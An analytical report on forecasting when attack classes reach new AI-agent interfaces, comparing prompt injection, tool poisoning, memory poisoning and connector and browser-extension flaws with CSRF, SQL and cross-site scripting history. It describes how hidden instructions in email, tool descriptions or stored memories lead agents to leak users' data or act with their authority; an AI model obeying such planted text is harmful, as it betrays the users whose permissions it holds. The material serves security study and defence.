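# Predicting new attack classes against AI agents as their interfaces spread

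## Agents, their interfaces and the forecasting question

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works toward a goal over several steps and acts on other systems. It can send an email, fill in a form or run code, whereas a chatbot only returns text for a person to act on. Interfaces are the channels through which an agent receives information or acts, such as a protocol for reaching outside tools, a web browser or control of a desktop. An affordance is something an interface lets the agent do, such as send mail or pay.

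Websites, smartphones and cloud services each attracted their own kinds of attack as people started using them. AI companies have released a series of new interfaces for agents since 2023, and the history of attacks on the older platforms may help predict which attacks will reach the next agent interface, and how soon.

### The agent loop

*Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of an agent with its own web browser, describes agents as AIs that work independently once a user has given them a task. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, defines an agent more fully as a system that interprets instructions, keeps track of its state, observes its surroundings, selects actions, and uses the outcome of each action in its next decision. The last property matters most for security, because anyone who controls what an action returns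 can influence what the agent does next.

In *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), OpenAI divided the loop behind Operator into perception, reasoning and action. First the software adds a screenshot to the model's context, which is all the text and images the model can use at that moment. The model then reasons about the next step using the current and earlier screenshots. It clicks, scrolls or types, and a new screenshot starts the next round. The loop ends when the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

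Agents can read a web page from screenshots, but *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) found that they more commonly extract the page's underlying structure and pass that to the model. Agents that do this can take in text that a person looking at the same page would not see.

### One task, from request to reply

Suppose a supplier emails Ana to propose a meeting, and she asks her agent to reply with times when her calendar is free.

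Before the agent does anything, the software puts descriptions of the available tools in the model's context so that the model can use them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which announced an early add-on system for its chatbot, explains that the model receives the documentation of every add-on the user has enabled. Outside developers write much of that documentation, and a dishonest developer can put instructions to the model in it, which is called tool poisoning.

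The agent now opens Ana's inbox with her login, using her authority for the first time. The supplier's message enters the context. Email is the most obvious entry point for untrusted content, since anyone who knows Ana's address can send her text. The agent then reads her calendar, again with her login. Most of the entries are her own, but outsiders write the titles and notes of the invitations they send. The model drafts a reply from a single context that holds Ana's request, the tool descriptions, the email and the calendar. Finally, the agent sends the reply from Ana's address, so the supplier has good reason to treat it as hers.

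If the email also contains an instruction to list all of Ana's appointments that month, the model may follow it and disclose them to a stranger in its reply. Nobody has broken into the mailbox or guessed a password, and the agent has used only permissions that Ana granted.

OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask the user for confirmation before it sends an email, and on email sites OpenAI required the user to watch the agent work. Both safeguards apply when the agent uses the user's authority, but they don't stop untrusted text from reaching the agent. They also depend on the user reading each draft carefully, which the user may stop doing after dozens of harmless ones.

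Stored memory can delay the effect of the same attack. Truong-Le and colleagues distinguish insertion, when an attacker places the content, from activation, when the content causes an action. An agent that saves notes from the supplier's email could act on them in another session weeks later.

### Vulnerabilities, attacks and classes

A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular system that an attacker can use. Mudryi and colleagues disclosed one in Browser Use, a popular open-source browsing agent. The flaw let an attacker bypass the agent's check on which web domains it may visit. It is listed in CVE, the public catalog of individual vulnerabilities in distributed software. A companion catalog, CWE, lists types of weakness, and security analysts assign CVE entries to those types. CWE entry 79, for instance, covers cross-site scripting, in which a website passes an attacker's code to its visitors'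 browsers.

An attack uses a flaw in a system, or the system's ordinary behavior, against the interests of its owner. The supplier's email is an attack even if every program involved works as its makers intended. An attack class groups attacks that share one cause. Truong-Le and colleagues also count individual attacks strictly by cause. They can count malicious instructions that arrive through web pages, emails, documents or tool outputs as one attack if all exploit the same confusion between instructions and data. They count two attacks that arrive in the same file separately if one works because the model follows text and the other because the computer runs code. They identified 284 distinct attacks from 98 sources, with a cutoff of July 2026, and sorted them into eight classes.

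The supplier's email is an example of prompt injection, a class of attack in which a language model follows text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The injection is indirect when, as here, the text arrives in content that the agent reads while working. Google explained in guidance for web developers, quoted by Search Engine Journal, that these attacks work because language models process instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), with no dependable boundary between them.

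Developers can fix a single vulnerability, such as the flawed domain check in Browser Use, but for prompt injection, which is a whole class of attacks, they have so far only lowered the success rate. Anthropic tested its browser extension, running Claude Opus 4.5, against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. It reported an attack success rate of about 1 percent, called that a meaningful risk, and added that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection."

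The second cause in Ana's case, the confused deputy problem, is much older than language models. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy had worked with the systems of Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Staff there had given a compiler, a program that translates source code, permission to write in its own directory to keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

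Hardy attributed the loss to the compiler's design, in which it "serves two masters." It had authority from the user and authority of its own, and it could not specify which it was using for a given file. He preferred a design in which a program refers to a file through a capability, a token that identifies the file and carries permission to write to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to give it a capability for that file, which he did not have.

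Hardy's account of when the flaw arose bears directly on forecasting. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became a vulnerability only when staff later gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy remarked that to notice this in advance, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The staff who added the permission had no particular reason to look at the debugging code.

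In an agent the two causes usually occur together, but either can occur alone. Prompt injection explains why the agent treats the stranger's words as an instruction, and the confused deputy explains why it follows that instruction with Ana's permissions. Hardy's user needed no injection, because the compiler accepted file names by design. An agent that is not logged in to anyone's accounts can still read a hostile web page, but it has no user's login to misuse. OpenAI offered a logged-out mode for the agent in its Atlas browser for this reason (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). In that mode the agent may still encounter hidden instructions, but it can expose less data and cannot act as the user on other sites.

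### When the interfaces appeared

Early interfaces required a connector for each service. With plugins, for example, a developer described each service to the model. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) instead announced a model that looks at a screen, moves a cursor and types, so it can in principle use any program made for people. A month later, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented MCP, a standard for connectors, as a replacement for custom integrations. A developer exposes data through an MCP server, and any application that includes an MCP client can connect to it. The first servers covered Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, among others.

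During 2025 agents moved closer to their users' accounts. Operator worked in a remote browser, whereas Atlas put the agent into the browser where the user was already logged in and had imported saved passwords. Anthropic introduced skills in the same month as Atlas, in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Skills* defines a skill as a folder of instructions, scripts and resources that the model loads when a task needs it.

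WebMCP, the newest of these interfaces, shifts work from the agent to the website, which declares tools that a visiting agent can call. Google announced it in *WebMCP is available for early preview* (2026). Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) gives the example of a flight-booking site with a search tool, so the agent doesn't have to find and operate the search form.

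| Interface | Maker | First release | Who could use it at first | What it lets an agent do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins | OpenAI | March 23, 2023 | Users and developers from a waitlist | Call outside services, read the web, run code |
| Computer use | Anthropic | October 22, 2024 | Developers, in a public beta | Work a desktop by screenshot, cursor and keyboard |
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic | November 25, 2024 | Anyone, as an open standard | Reach data and tools through a common protocol |
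| Operator | OpenAI | January 23, 2025 | Pro subscribers in the United States | Act on websites in a remote browser |
| Agent Skills | Anthropic | October 16, 2025 | Claude users; open standard from December 18, 2025 | Load instructions and scripts for a task |
| Atlas, agent mode | OpenAI | October 21, 2025 | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers | Act in the user's own browser and logged-in sites |
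| WebMCP | Google | February 10, 2026 | Members of a preview program | Call tools that a web page declares |

These are release dates, and adoption can lag well behind them. At launch, Anthropic's computer-use model completed 14.9 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of general computer skills, working from screenshots alone. OpenAI's model reached 38.1 percent three months later, compared with 72.4 percent for people. Both agents failed most of the tasks, so probably few users gave them access to real accounts. Any low number of attacks in the first year may be due more to that limited use than to the strength of the design.

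Product releases are also poor starting dates for a record, because products come and go faster than the interfaces they include. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025. It then scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026, less than ten months after launch. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, it told users that the browser agent would continue in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. A record that followed Atlas from its release would stop in August 2026, even though agents went on acting in browsers.

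### Two questions, and two kinds of prediction

The questions are whether an attack class follows the adoption of an interface with any regularity, and whether knowing the usual delay would help the people who design the next interface.

The answer to the factual question depends largely on how the attack classes are defined. Three of the eight classes in *Agents of Chaos* cover attacks on tool and MCP interfaces, attacks through computer-use and coding agents, and attacks through skills and other supply-chain components. An attack on MCP cannot predate MCP, so a class defined by its interface always appears after it, and that order is not evidence that new interfaces produce new classes. Defining classes by cause makes the question testable. By that standard, a hidden instruction in the output of a WebMCP tool is an old class reaching a new interface, and a new class would need a cause that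 nobody had described before. Both matter to designers, but the spread of an old class to a new interface is far easier to predict.

Forecasters can largely predict which class of attack will appear by reading an interface's design. An interface that takes in outsiders' text and also holds the owner's permissions is open to prompt injection, and its makers have generally known this. OpenAI reported in its plugins announcement that testers working with the company had found, before launch, that plugins without safeguards could perform prompt injection and send fraudulent email. Anthropic, in *Developing a computer use model*, named prompt injection as a concern for a model that reads screenshots from machines connected to the internet.

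Predicting when an attack will appear is harder and needs a different kind of evidence. Jason Martin of the security firm HiddenLayer published *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (2024) two days after Anthropic released the computer use feature. Those two days only measure the time from release to a researcher's article. Criminals could take far longer to use an attack on victims, depending on how many people use the interface and what an attacker stands to gain. A warning without a date is also a weak forecast, because the attack could always come later and so the warning can never be proven wrong.

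Predicting when attacks will arrive is useful if the designer could still change something in response. If attacks of a known class arrive within days of release, the safeguards have to be in place at release, and a more exact date wouldn't change that. If they typically take a year or more, the designer would have time to release in stages, watch for the first real cases, and hold back the riskiest affordances until defenses improve.

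Such choices are still open for WebMCP. In October 2026, Google still listed it as a proposed standard that was subject to change (Google, 2026). Websites could try it only in an origin trial, a time-limited test of an experimental browser feature, which Google had opened in June with Chrome 149 (Google, 2026). In security guidance first published on the same day as the trial, Google warned developers about prompt injection and asked them to label any tool output containing other people's content as untrusted (Google, 2026). Google could name this class of attack without a historical record of delays, but such a record might have helped it judge how long a label that depends on each developer's cooperation would be enough.

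## How the delay between an interface and an attack class is measured

Anyone who wants to record how long an attack class took to reach an interface has to decide when the interface began and when the attack class arrived. The calculation itself is a subtraction:

delay = date of the end event − date of the starting event

The main difficulty in measuring the delay is choosing which events mark its start and end. For one well-documented attack on websites, the measured delay ranges from zero to 14 years depending on that choice.

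### Starting events and end events

The delay can start when the designers publish the interface's specification, when outsiders can first use the interface, or when it reaches a stated level of adoption, such as a million weekly users. MCP's specification and release came on the same day. Adoption is probably the best starting point for predicting crime, but it is the hardest to date because it requires usage figures from the right years. The person keeping the record has to set the adoption threshold before looking at the attacks, because otherwise they could easily pick one that makes the delays look regular.

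An attack class has several milestones. Someone describes it, someone demonstrates that it works, and people settle on a name. A catalog such as CVE begins to list examples, criminals use the attack on real victims (exploitation in the wild), and developers adopt a standard defense. These events don't have to come in that order.

Which pair of dates to use depends on who is asking. A designer asking whether a careful review could have caught the problem before release needs the time from specification to first description. A company deciding how long to keep a product in limited preview needs the time from release to demonstration, since a published demonstration gives other people something to copy. A bank deciding when to worry about customers' agents needs the time from adoption to exploitation in the wild. The dates when the attack class was named and first cataloged matter mainly to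 people who search for and count vulnerabilities. For users, the time from first description to standard defense may matter most, because it measures how long they were exposed to a known problem.

### The dates for cross-site request forgery

In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. When someone logs in to a bank, the bank's site typically stores a small piece of data, called a cookie, in the browser. The browser sends the cookie back with each later request to the bank, even if a different site's page prompted the request. A hostile page can therefore direct the browser to an address at the bank that orders a transfer, and the bank receives the order with a valid cookie. Zeller and Felten (2008), in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, explained that a web login shows a site that a request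 came from a certain user's browser, but not that the user wanted it.

The interface in this example is the cookie. Netscape released the first public version of its browser, with support for cookies, in September 1994. The formal standard, *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), followed in February 1997. The delay before an attack class can be measured from either date, and the two are 29 months apart.

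People disagree about the first description of this attack. *"ClientSideTrojan" bug* (Sitaker, 2000), posted on May 9, 2000 to Bugtraq, a mailing list about software vulnerabilities, reported that Zope and many other web systems had a confused-deputy problem. Zope is a system for building websites and managing them through a browser. Sitaker pointed to a page by the Zope community, *Client side trojan issue*, which described how a hostile page could make an administrator's browser delete a web server. The Zope developers had also tested the attack successfully on Netscape's server software and some webmail services, so the description and the demonstration have the same date. Huseby (2004), writing on another security mailing list, knew of no earlier description.

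Weimer (2007) found a possible earlier description of CSRF in the cookie standard of February 1997. Kristol and Montulli wrote there that a malicious author could make a browser start or continue a session with a server in another domain, for example through an image that loads automatically. They called this a possible security problem and told browser makers to restrict it. However, they discussed only sessions and privacy, and did not mention a forged request that the other server carries out. The Zope page of May 2000 covers both the cause and the damage, so it is the better choice for the first description of CSRF. The 1997 date would still be reasonable for a study of whether designers had any warning.

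The Zope developers called the attack a client-side trojan. Peter Watkins (2001) gave it its present name on June 15, 2001, in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*. He was replying to another Bugtraq post, *The Dangers of Allowing Users to Post Images*, which reported that three message-board products were susceptible. Because the name changed, anyone building a record by searching for "CSRF" will not find the Zope page.

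Watkins also outlined a defense that later became common. The site puts a one-time code in its own form and rejects any request without it, and a hostile page normally cannot read the code. Adoption was slow. In April 2002, Bleutgen (2002) wrote on a list for Zope developers that he had found nothing new on the Zope page since the previous October. More than seven years after Watkins's post, Zeller and Felten were still urging the makers of web frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build sites, to include such protection and turn it on by default. Dating the defense from its first proposal would put it in 2001, at least seven years before it was standard.

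The date of first exploitation in the wild has the weakest evidence. Burns (2005), in *Cross Site Reference Forgery*, wrote that attackers had exploited CSRF in some form since before the turn of the millennium, but he named no case. If he was right, exploitation began within about five years of the first cookies and before the Zope page. A Stanford research page, *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, calls the vulnerability "widely exploited," but its summary gives no starting date either. Nobody can therefore properly calculate the delay between the interface and the first exploitation of CSRF, which is the delay that matters most to victims.

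### Catalog entries and major sites

By 2006 CSRF had been public for six years, yet it made up less than 0.1 percent of that year's CVE entries, according to MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE*. MITRE, which maintains the CVE catalog, thought CSRF was probably far more common, because security consultants regularly found it in work for clients while other researchers apparently weren't looking for it. CVE also excluded flaws in a single website's custom code, so a bank's own site could be open to CSRF for years without adding an entry.

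The flaws on well-known sites were of that excluded kind. In October 2006, *More on Netflix's CSRF advisory* (Grossman, 2006) discussed Dave Ferguson's report that an attacker could add films to a Netflix customer's queue and change the customer's name and address. Zeller and Felten then surveyed about ten popular sites and described flaws on four. An attacker could have moved money out of accounts at ING Direct, taken over accounts at MetaFilter, collected email addresses from New York Times members, and performed nearly any user action on YouTube. Willison (2008) quoted their announcement on his blog on September 29, 2008. They had notified the New York Times in September 2007, so the date a flaw was "reported" can differ by a year depending on whether it means the notice to the site or the public announcement.

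The table gives the delays from both starting dates. The row for CVE entries needs a threshold, and 1 percent is arbitrary but simple.

| End event | Date | Delay from release of cookies (September 1994) | Delay from specification (February 1997) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the cookie standard | February 1997 | 2 years 5 months | None |
| Description and test by Zope developers | May 2000 | 5 years 8 months | 3 years 3 months |
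| Present name | June 2001 | 6 years 9 months | 4 years 4 months |
| Report of a flaw at Netflix | October 2006 | 12 years 1 month | 9 years 8 months |
| Announcement of flaws at four major sites | September 2008 | 14 years | 11 years 7 months |
| 1 percent of CVE entries | Between 2007 and 2025 | About 12 to 31 years | About 10 to 28 years |

The last row gives a range because there are only two readings of the share. It was below 0.1 percent in 2006, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reported 1,750 assignments to CSRF in a dataset of 39,080 CVE records, or about 4.5 percent. The share must have passed 1 percent between those readings. At the end of 2006, an analyst could have said only that the delay had already lasted more than 12 years and had not ended. Leaving out such unfinished cases would make delays look shorter than they are, because only attack classes that had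 already arrived would count.

A high share of catalog entries also doesn't mean attackers are using the flaws. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranked CSRF third, but none of the CSRF entries it counted was in KEV, a US government catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Forecasts of CVE entries and of attacks on real victims could therefore show opposite trends for the same class.

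The delay for CSRF can be correctly dated as 14 years, which supports the view that attacks follow new interfaces slowly, or as zero, which supports the view that designers knew from the start. Comparisons between platforms are therefore only fair if they measure between the same events. From release to demonstration, the delay was 5 years and 8 months for CSRF and two days for Claude's computer use feature, measured to the publication of Jason Martin's article. Even these delays are not fully comparable, because Martin applied a class that researchers already knew to a new interface, while the Zope developers were working out an attack that most web developers had not heard of.

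### When two attacks belong to one class

The Zope developers may not have found a new class. CGISecurity (2008), a web security site, began its account of who discovered CSRF with Norm Hardy's 1988 paper on the confused deputy. If CSRF is Hardy's problem with a browser in place of a compiler, it was first described about six years before cookies, and the delay is about minus six years. A negative delay means that an old class reached a new interface. If the class covers only websites that accept an automatically attached login as proof of the user's wishes, it was new in 2000, and the delay is 5 years and 8 months. Both definitions group attacks by cause, but the first defines the cause more broadly.

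The same choice comes up for agents. *Agents of Chaos*, a November 2026 review by Truong-Le and colleagues, counts two observations as separate attacks if they have different causes or materially different attack surfaces. It also separates them if a difference in the attacker's access, the delivery, the point of insertion, the condition for activation or an indispensable target makes the attack process different. Different wording, a different victim model or a different kind of damage is not enough. The review then assigns each attack to exactly one class, according to its decisive cause.

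The 284 attacks come from 98 of 186 candidate sources and fall into eight classes. The largest class is tool and MCP attacks, with 70, followed by prompt injection with 57 and attacks through skills and other supply-chain components with 51. The smallest, manipulation of an agent's goals and plans, has 11.

Suppose the attacker targets Ana's agent by placing the instruction to list her appointments in an email, on a web page and in a shared document that one of her tools retrieves. All three belong to one class, prompt injection, and under the reviewers' rule they also count as a single attack.

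The answer is less certain if the attacker controls the tool. Anyone can send Ana an email, but an attacker who wants to write a tool's output may first have to persuade her to install his tool. A coder could reasonably treat that difference in access as a separate attack. When an attacker hid the instruction in a tool's description, the reviewers classified the case under tool and MCP attacks rather than prompt injection, because they considered manipulation of the tool interface decisive. But the cause is the same as in the email case. For forecasting, it seems better to keep the case under prompt injection, since a class defined by its interface will always look new.

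The reviewers' coding suggests that classes are easier to agree on than individual attacks. Before reconciling their lists, two coders had identified 280 and 251 attacks. Only 164 of the 367 attacks on the combined list, or 45 percent, had been identified by both. The coders chose the same class for 79 percent of the 159 shared attacks that both had classified. A forecast based on the number of distinct attacks each year would therefore use the less reliable part of the data.

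Hossain, Hossain and Ansari's August 2026 review, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, divides the field differently. It screened 743 records, kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, and found 13 types of vulnerability. It groups these by where in the agent they occur, in layers called perception, brain, action and interaction. Prompt injection belongs to perception and tool misuse to action. The supplier's email to Ana involves both, since the agent reads the instruction and then misuses its permission to send mail. A coder could put a paper about it in either layer, depending on which step they consider primary.

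The reviews list 13 attack classes in August and eight in November because the reviewers divided the field differently. Hossain and colleagues placed 4.7 percent of their papers in the action layer, while Truong-Le and colleagues found tool, MCP and action-layer attacks in 21.4 percent of theirs. The later review includes sources up to July 2026 and can count a paper under several classes, whereas the earlier one ends in December 2025 and records one primary type for each paper. Some of the gap could be real growth in research on tools, but we can't tell how much from these two figures.

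Counts from long-running catalogs can also rise or fall when the counting rules or categories change, even if the software doesn't. In the 2025 data, MITRE counted 219 CVE entries under one weakness type, improper management of privileges, but would have counted 633 if it had included the subtypes. MITRE changed the structure of the weakness catalog again in version 5.0, according to its *News & Events* (2026).

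A record of delays therefore needs one fixed list of classes, with the route of each attack noted separately. Truong-Le and colleagues already code the point of insertion separately from the class, so readers of their data can distinguish attacks inserted through outside content from those inserted through tool output. In such a record, prompt injection would be one class with an arrival date for each interface. For computer use, the first public demonstration would date from no later than October 24, 2024, when Martin published his article.

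## Data read as instructions, from web pages to prompts

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection and cross-site scripting, which web developers have dealt with since the 1990s. In all three, a program combines its owner's instructions with text from an outsider and passes the result to a database, a browser or a language model. If the receiver can't reliably distinguish the two, the outsider can put a command where the owner expected data.

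### SQL injection

Many websites keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop lets visitors search for products by name. The simplest search page pastes whatever the visitor types into a half-written command and sends the result to the database. But SQL uses punctuation to mark where a piece of data ends, so a visitor who types that punctuation can end the data early and add a command of their own. The database receives one valid string and runs all of it with the shop's permissions.

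Jeff Forristal, also known as Rain Forest Puppy, wrote the first public discussion of SQL injection in 1998. In his account, reported in *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (Kerner, 2013), he was writing in December 1998 about how to break into Windows NT servers when he found that he could "completely change the way SQL works." He said few websites used full Microsoft SQL Server databases at the time, and many used simpler ones built on Microsoft Access.

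The small number of full databases may help explain why mass attacks took so long to appear. According to the organizers of the Pwnie Awards, yearly prizes for successes and failures in security, automated attacks compromised more than half a million websites in 2008. That was about ten years after Forristal's discovery. Criminals may have attacked databases on a smaller scale before then, so the ten years measure only the time until they attacked websites in bulk.

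The standard defense against SQL injection is the parameterized query. The developer sends the database a command with empty slots, and the database works out the command's structure before it handles anything the visitor typed. It then puts the visitor's text into a slot, where the text can only be a value. Punctuation that would have ended the data early is treated as part of that value, so the defense doesn't depend on the developer listing every dangerous character.

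Parameterized queries work because SQL has a formal grammar and because the developer knows in advance which command the page needs. A slot can hold a value but not, for example, the name of the sort column, so the developer has to handle that choice separately, usually with a fixed list. Parameterized queries also don't protect code that still pastes text into commands.

### Cross-site scripting

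Netscape added JavaScript to its browser in late 1995, which let web pages contain small programs as well as text. A browser gives each script the authority of the site whose page contains it. A script in a bank's page can read that page, while a script in another site's page normally cannot. An attacker who gets a script into the bank's page therefore gains the bank's authority in the visitor's browser.

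On February 2, 2000, the CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University group that published warnings about security flaws, described the problem in *Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests*. One of the two routes it covers for an attacker's script is a message board, where one user posts text that other users' browsers display. Developers had long guarded against this because they could see that they were showing one person's text to another.

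Many of them had overlooked the other route, in which a site repeats a visitor's input back to the same visitor, as a search page often does. An attacker can put the input in a link, and the victim submits it by clicking. This route had seemed harmless because nobody would want to attack themselves.

CERT had received no reports of malicious exploitation when it published its advisory on cross-site scripting. Two days later, Hollebeek (2000), in *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory*, wrote that the press was mistaken in believing, among other things, that hackers had never exploited the problem, and cited attacks on Microsoft's Hotmail and one on eBay. He added that security experts and hackers had long known of the problem, and that it was a class of attacks rather than a single bug. The advisory came about four years after JavaScript, but exploitation had started sooner, so an analyst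 who relied on CERT for the date of first exploitation would have overestimated the delay between JavaScript's release and the first attacks.

CERT told users that they could turn scripts off, though they might lose features they needed, and that nothing they did would solve the problem completely. Developers had to fix it, which they could do by encoding outsiders' text before putting it in a page. Encoding replaces each character that a browser would treat as markup with a code that displays the same character, so the visitor sees the text as someone typed it and the browser doesn't run it. CERT warned that trying to strip out dangerous characters instead would leave some risks.

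Later tools for building web pages encode text automatically, and browser makers have added protections, such as a setting that hides login cookies from scripts. Cross-site scripting was still first on MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. Developers have to use the right encoding everywhere outside text appears, and an attacker can exploit a single omission.

Sites that let users post formatted text have a harder problem. They can't encode everything, because the browser has to interpret some of the markup, so they must allow harmless markup and block the rest. An agent that handles email always has this problem, because the messages have to affect what it does.

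### From the user's prompt to retrieved content

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, just after Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, would ignore a developer's instructions if a user told it to. Willison named it after SQL injection because developers were joining their own instructions to a stranger's text, as the makers of vulnerable search pages had done with SQL.

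Those early attacks were direct: the attacker typed the text himself. Often he was the only user in the conversation, so he could embarrass the chatbot's developer but had no other user to steal from. In February 2023, a month before OpenAI announced plugins, Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the victim's own software fetches the attacker's text. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) lists web pages, PDFs, code comments and software package descriptions among the places where attackers hide such instructions.

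Connectors gave ChatGPT many more such places to read from. OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents*, an entry in its AI incident monitor dated August 6, 2025, covers a demonstration in which one document was enough to steal data from linked services such as Google Drive, without the victim clicking on anything. The demonstration came about four months before the connectors' wider release, since they left beta testing only in December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

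The security firm Radware then found another attack through connectors, which could persist in an account and spread from one victim to others. Radware's *ZombieAgent* warns that attackers could hide instructions in any resource ChatGPT reads through a connector, including emails, support tickets and shared folders. OpenAI patched the flaw on December 16, but it could not stop connectors from bringing in outsiders' text without making them useless.

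Willison observed in *The Summer of Johann* that prompt injection was still widespread in August 2025, almost three years after people began to discuss it. He was reviewing a series of reports by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. In what Willison considered an alarming number of cases, the company responsible had not fixed the flaw within the 90 or 120 days Rehberger allowed before publishing.

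Attackers can also use cross-site scripting, an older class of attack, to deliver prompt injections. Researchers at the security firm Koi showed that a malicious website could exploit a cross-site scripting flaw to send prompts to Anthropic's Chrome extension without a click from the user. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that the extension has more than three million users. Anthropic has since patched the flaw.

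### Instructions that stay in memory

Cross-site scripting also has a stored form. An attacker posts text to a site, the site saves it, and the browsers of later visitors run it. In its 2000 advisory, CERT described how an attack could last on a single victim's computer. A script that ran once could add malicious code to the victim's cookie for the site. If the site copied that part of the cookie into its pages, the code would run again on later visits, even if the victim arrived through a trustworthy link.

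Attackers can also leave instructions in an agent's memory. *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (Schneier, 2024) describes Rehberger's 2024 report that attackers could store false information and malicious instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. OpenAI at first closed the report and labeled the flaw a safety issue rather than a security concern.

In stored cross-site scripting, the website saves the attacker's post automatically, and its developer can encode the text each time a page displays it. In memory poisoning, the attacker first has to get the agent's model to store the text, because the model selects what to save and may reword it. Once stored, the text is harder to defend against than a malicious post. It looks like one of the agent's own notes unless the software records where each memory came from, and no encoding lets a model use a note while guaranteeing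 that it won't follow an instruction in it.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) measured how often such an attack works from beginning to end. The attacker could send only one email and could not see what the agent did with it. To succeed, the attack had to make the agent save a false memory, reply to the user without mentioning it, and act on it in a later session. The researchers trained a model to write these emails by having it practice on a local imitation of a personal agent.

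The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases against the personal agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running Sonnet 4.6. It also worked on other agents and another type of memory, and remained effective against the defenses the researchers tried.

These rates depend partly on what the user can see. Zhang and colleagues assumed that users read the agent's replies but not its tool calls, and that they rarely look through its memory. That seems realistic for most users. A product could weaken the attack by having ordinary software, rather than the model, notify the user of every new memory, although users might soon ignore the notices.

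### Four findings in July 2026

On July 20, 2026, the technology news site The Next Web reported that four research teams had exposed weaknesses in AI agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026) argued in *AI agent security* that the same flaw lay behind all four findings, and that a model's mistakes become exploitable once people give it their mail, their calendar, a memory and the power to act. *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a digest by the security company Adversa AI, describes the shared cause as the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

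That describes well what makes an agent worth attacking, but at least three of the findings have different causes. Judging by Constantin's description, one of them is the memory experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a clear case of data read as instructions.

Manifold Security found that another browser extension could start tasks in Claude for Chrome by faking a user's click. Claude's extension can start nine preset tasks, such as reading Gmail or checking a calendar, when the user clicks on Anthropic's website. Browsers mark clicks that a script has generated, but Claude's extension didn't check for the mark, TechRadar (2026) reported. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 with the default settings, and 9.6 if the user had allowed Claude to act without approval.

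The attacker needs a malicious extension already in the victim's browser that can run scripts on Anthropic's site. With the default settings, the user also has to approve the task (The Hacker News, 2026). In May, Anthropic had responded to an earlier flaw by limiting outside requests to the fixed set of tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports the researchers' objection that this did not change who could make requests. The attack still worked when Manifold retested it on July 7.

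In Manifold's attack, the extension accepts a request without checking that the user made it. The attack doesn't need hostile text to persuade the model, so it would work just as well on a model that separated data from instructions perfectly. That makes it much closer to cross-site request forgery. Manifold's attacker does run code, although Adversa AI wrote that the entry point in the July exploits was always content the agent read and never code the attacker ran.

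PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June. Of these, 931 changed after going live, and developers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, usually without notifying users or asking for consent again. A company that reviewed a connector in May could have been running something quite different by July.

OpenAI had also added a field to ChatGPT through which a connector's developer can write instructions directly into the model's context. No connector used it in early May, but 283 did by the end of June. PromptArmor found that most of them used it to help agents work with the connector properly. But some instructions could have effects that users wouldn't want. One connector's developer instructed agents to submit feedback whenever a tool gave poor results, and the feedback could contain sensitive data from the user's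 work.

PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reports that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to call a second AI service. With those connectors, another model may process an outsider's text before the user's agent receives the result.

### Whether the comparison with SQL injection holds

The UK National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is misleading and could be dangerous. A database can keep commands separate from values, but a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to favor its owner's instructions, or mark which text comes from outside, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed.

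The NCSC therefore doubted that anything would ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterized queries can eliminate SQL injection. It advised developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary software controls. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. The NCSC also feared that developers who expected a complete fix would repeat the wave of breaches that followed the spread of database-backed websites.

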